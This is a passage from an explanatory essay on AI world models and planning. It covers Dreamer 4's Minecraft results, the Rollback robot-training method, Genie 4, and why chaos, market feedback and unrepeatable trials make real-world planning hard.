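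The test was to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Over 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A policy based on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 was the first program to find diamonds without practising in the game, but it followed a list of subtasks written by the researchers, so it did not have to discover the order in which to make the tools.

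The model generates 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, and the game runs at 20, so imagining a step takes almost as long as playing it (about 48 milliseconds versus 50). A person could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall, inside the model, compared with five in the best earlier model. However, the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes turned into other items.

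Video was almost as useful without a record of the player's actions. When the researchers supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model kept 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. Robots might therefore learn much of what they need from ordinary video. The researchers also trained the model on robot recordings, and people could use it to move objects with an imagined robot. The researchers did not test a policy on a real robot.

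### Rewinding a video model

A learned model can return to an earlier moment, unlike a real robot. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to improve a robot's policy. The method returns to a moment partway through a recorded attempt and samples different movements from the policy. A video model predicts what the cameras would show and how the robot's joints would move. Another network estimates whether the simulated attempt succeeded, and Monte Carlo tree search selects which moments to make more attempts from.

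Suppose one movement leads to success in three of four imagined continuations, and another from the same moment succeeds in one of four. The method divides each success rate by the best one, giving 1 and 0.33, and converts the results to grades of 5 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The policy trains on these grades. When it controls the robot, it generates movements intended to merit a grade of 5, without searching.

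The researchers tested it on removing blocks from a Jenga tower, tossing a ball into a bucket and playing a tabletop version of curling. One robot practised for eight hours while 40 graphics processors ran the search and eight trained the policy.

| Training method | Jenga | Ball tossing | Curling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 48.7% | 23.3% | 48.9% |
| Learning from real attempts | 56.0% | 25.6% | 51.1% |
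| Same video model, without rewinding | 58.7% | 28.9% | 52.6% |
| Rollback | 69.3% | 40.0% | 64.4% |
| Human players | Not tested | 31.5% | 58.4% |

Each trained policy's ball-tossing rate comes from 90 throws, so Rollback's 11-point lead over the next-best method could be chance. But Rollback had a similar lead in all three tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result. The human scores are averages for only three people.

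Rollback worked much better when the researchers kept updating the video model with data from real attempts. Without these updates, success at ball tossing reached only 26.7%. In one curling example, the original model wrongly moved a stone from the centre of the target to its edge, which could change the score. The researchers measured such errors by replaying recorded actions in each model. From the first to the last quarter of a curling attempt, the average pixel error rose from 12.5 to 23.7 in the original model and from 10.5 to 14.5 in the updated one. The updated model had an advantage because it had trained on those same attempts. In Jenga, the updated model's error grew by 74% over sequences of 150 to 275 frames. Because of this growth in error, the researchers prefer to branch from real moments instead of generating long sequences.

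### Genie and other interactive video models

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that a person can explore like a video game. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the newest version in October 2026, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. The model became available to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan in November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). According to *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026), Google's Gemini language models work in the background to keep the world consistent, but long sessions still produce visible errors.

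So far, no published result seems to show that searching inside Genie helped a planner make better decisions in a real task. A world can convince a visitor without being accurate enough for planning. Hafner and colleagues found that the earlier Genie 3 struggled with the exact physics of objects, and its only controls were camera movements and a general "interact" button. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) consider it less well established that learned worlds can keep track of their state over time. Planners need this because a plan that depends on a door fails if the door disappears while out of view.

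Speed is also an obstacle. V-JEPA 2-AC makes 8,000 predictions per decision, each covering a quarter of a second. One copy of a model that ran no faster than real time would need 33 minutes to make them. Rollback shows that search in a video model can help, but its model was specialised for robots and the search took place during training. Researchers have also used Google's Veo video model to estimate how well robot policies will perform, which requires far fewer predictions than a search.

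### Markets, politics and other people

The laws of physics do not change while a robot learns them. Markets and politics are harder to model because people respond to what the planner does and the planner can rarely repeat a trial. Even where the rules are fixed and known, a tiny error in the starting state can make a forecast fail.

The rule x′ = 4x(1 − x), which turns one number between 0 and 1 into another, shows how this happens. On average, a small error in x doubles at every step. If a planner knows x to within a millionth, its forecast is useless after about 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Measuring x a thousand times more precisely adds only ten steps. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic, and the weather is the best-known example. A chess program avoids the problem because it knows the position exactly. It isn't clear whether markets are chaotic in this sense, but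 small events can have large effects on them.

A planner's own actions can also make its forecast wrong. Suppose a fund's model, trained on past prices, predicts that a share will rise from $100 to $102. The fund buys so many shares that it pays $101.50 on average, then pushes the price down when it sells and receives only $100.50. It loses a dollar per share, even though the price might have reached $102 if the fund hadn't traded.

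The fund could learn to predict this effect by trading, but other traders may notice its strategy and start to buy before it does, and then its data about their behaviour will be out of date. Governments face the same problem, which economists call the Lucas critique, when a new policy changes the behaviour that their models describe. Poker players also respond to each other's strategies, but the rules of poker fix what each player can do and what each outcome is worth. Nobody can list every action open to a rival company or a foreign government, or be sure what it wants.

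Planning outside games is harder to learn when trials can't be repeated. MuZero could compress the same video clip many times, but a political party can't run the same election twice with different policies. If one strategy succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%, an experimenter would need about 1,600 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A country that votes every four years holds only 25 elections in a century, and its voters and parties change in the meantime.

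### Replanning, experiments and coarser plans

In the BBC article *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, David Silver, one of MuZero's creators, said that "no-one gives us a rulebook" for how the real world works, but that people still manage to make plans. Useful planning therefore does not always require an exact simulator, although people's plans for markets and politics often fail.

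Replanning after each observation can make up for a poor model. In one of V-JEPA 2-AC's tests, the right movement was 10 cm, but the model rated a movement of about 5 cm as best. A planner that always covered half the remaining distance would still be within 1 cm of its target after four movements. In the real tests, the arm came within 4 cm. Replanning also works in the chaotic example if the planner measures x again every five steps, because an error of one millionth grows only to about 32 millionths before the next measurement.

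Replanning requires observations that arrive before the damage is done. A robot that has knocked over a Jenga tower cannot correct its plan, and a government may not see the effects of a school reform for 20 years. Replanning also does not correct a wrong belief about those later effects, since the planner will make the same mistake each time it plans.

Experiments can correct such beliefs. Rollback's real attempts did this for its video model, and YouTube could try MuZero on part of its traffic before using it more widely. Companies and governments can run trials too, but the results may not hold on a larger scale. A small purchase reveals little about how far a large one would move the price. A training scheme may help a few workers get jobs by giving them an advantage over others that would disappear if everyone took part.

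Planning at a coarser level avoids predictions the planner does not need. In the chaotic example, nobody can forecast x after 100 steps, but its average over a long run is 0.5 from almost any starting point. Similarly, a shop can order coats for the winter without knowing the weather on any particular day. This works only if the decision depends on the average, so it would not help someone choosing a date for an outdoor wedding.

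The robot and Minecraft results provide some evidence that coarse plans can work. V-JEPA 2-AC planned one movement ahead but completed tasks of up to 18 movements, because pictures divided the tasks into stages. For Dreamer 4, a list of subtasks divided an hour-long game in the same way. People chose the stages in both cases. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) lists reasoning at several levels and planning over long periods among the main unsolved problems for world models. In politics, choosing the stages would require predicting how people will respond to each one.
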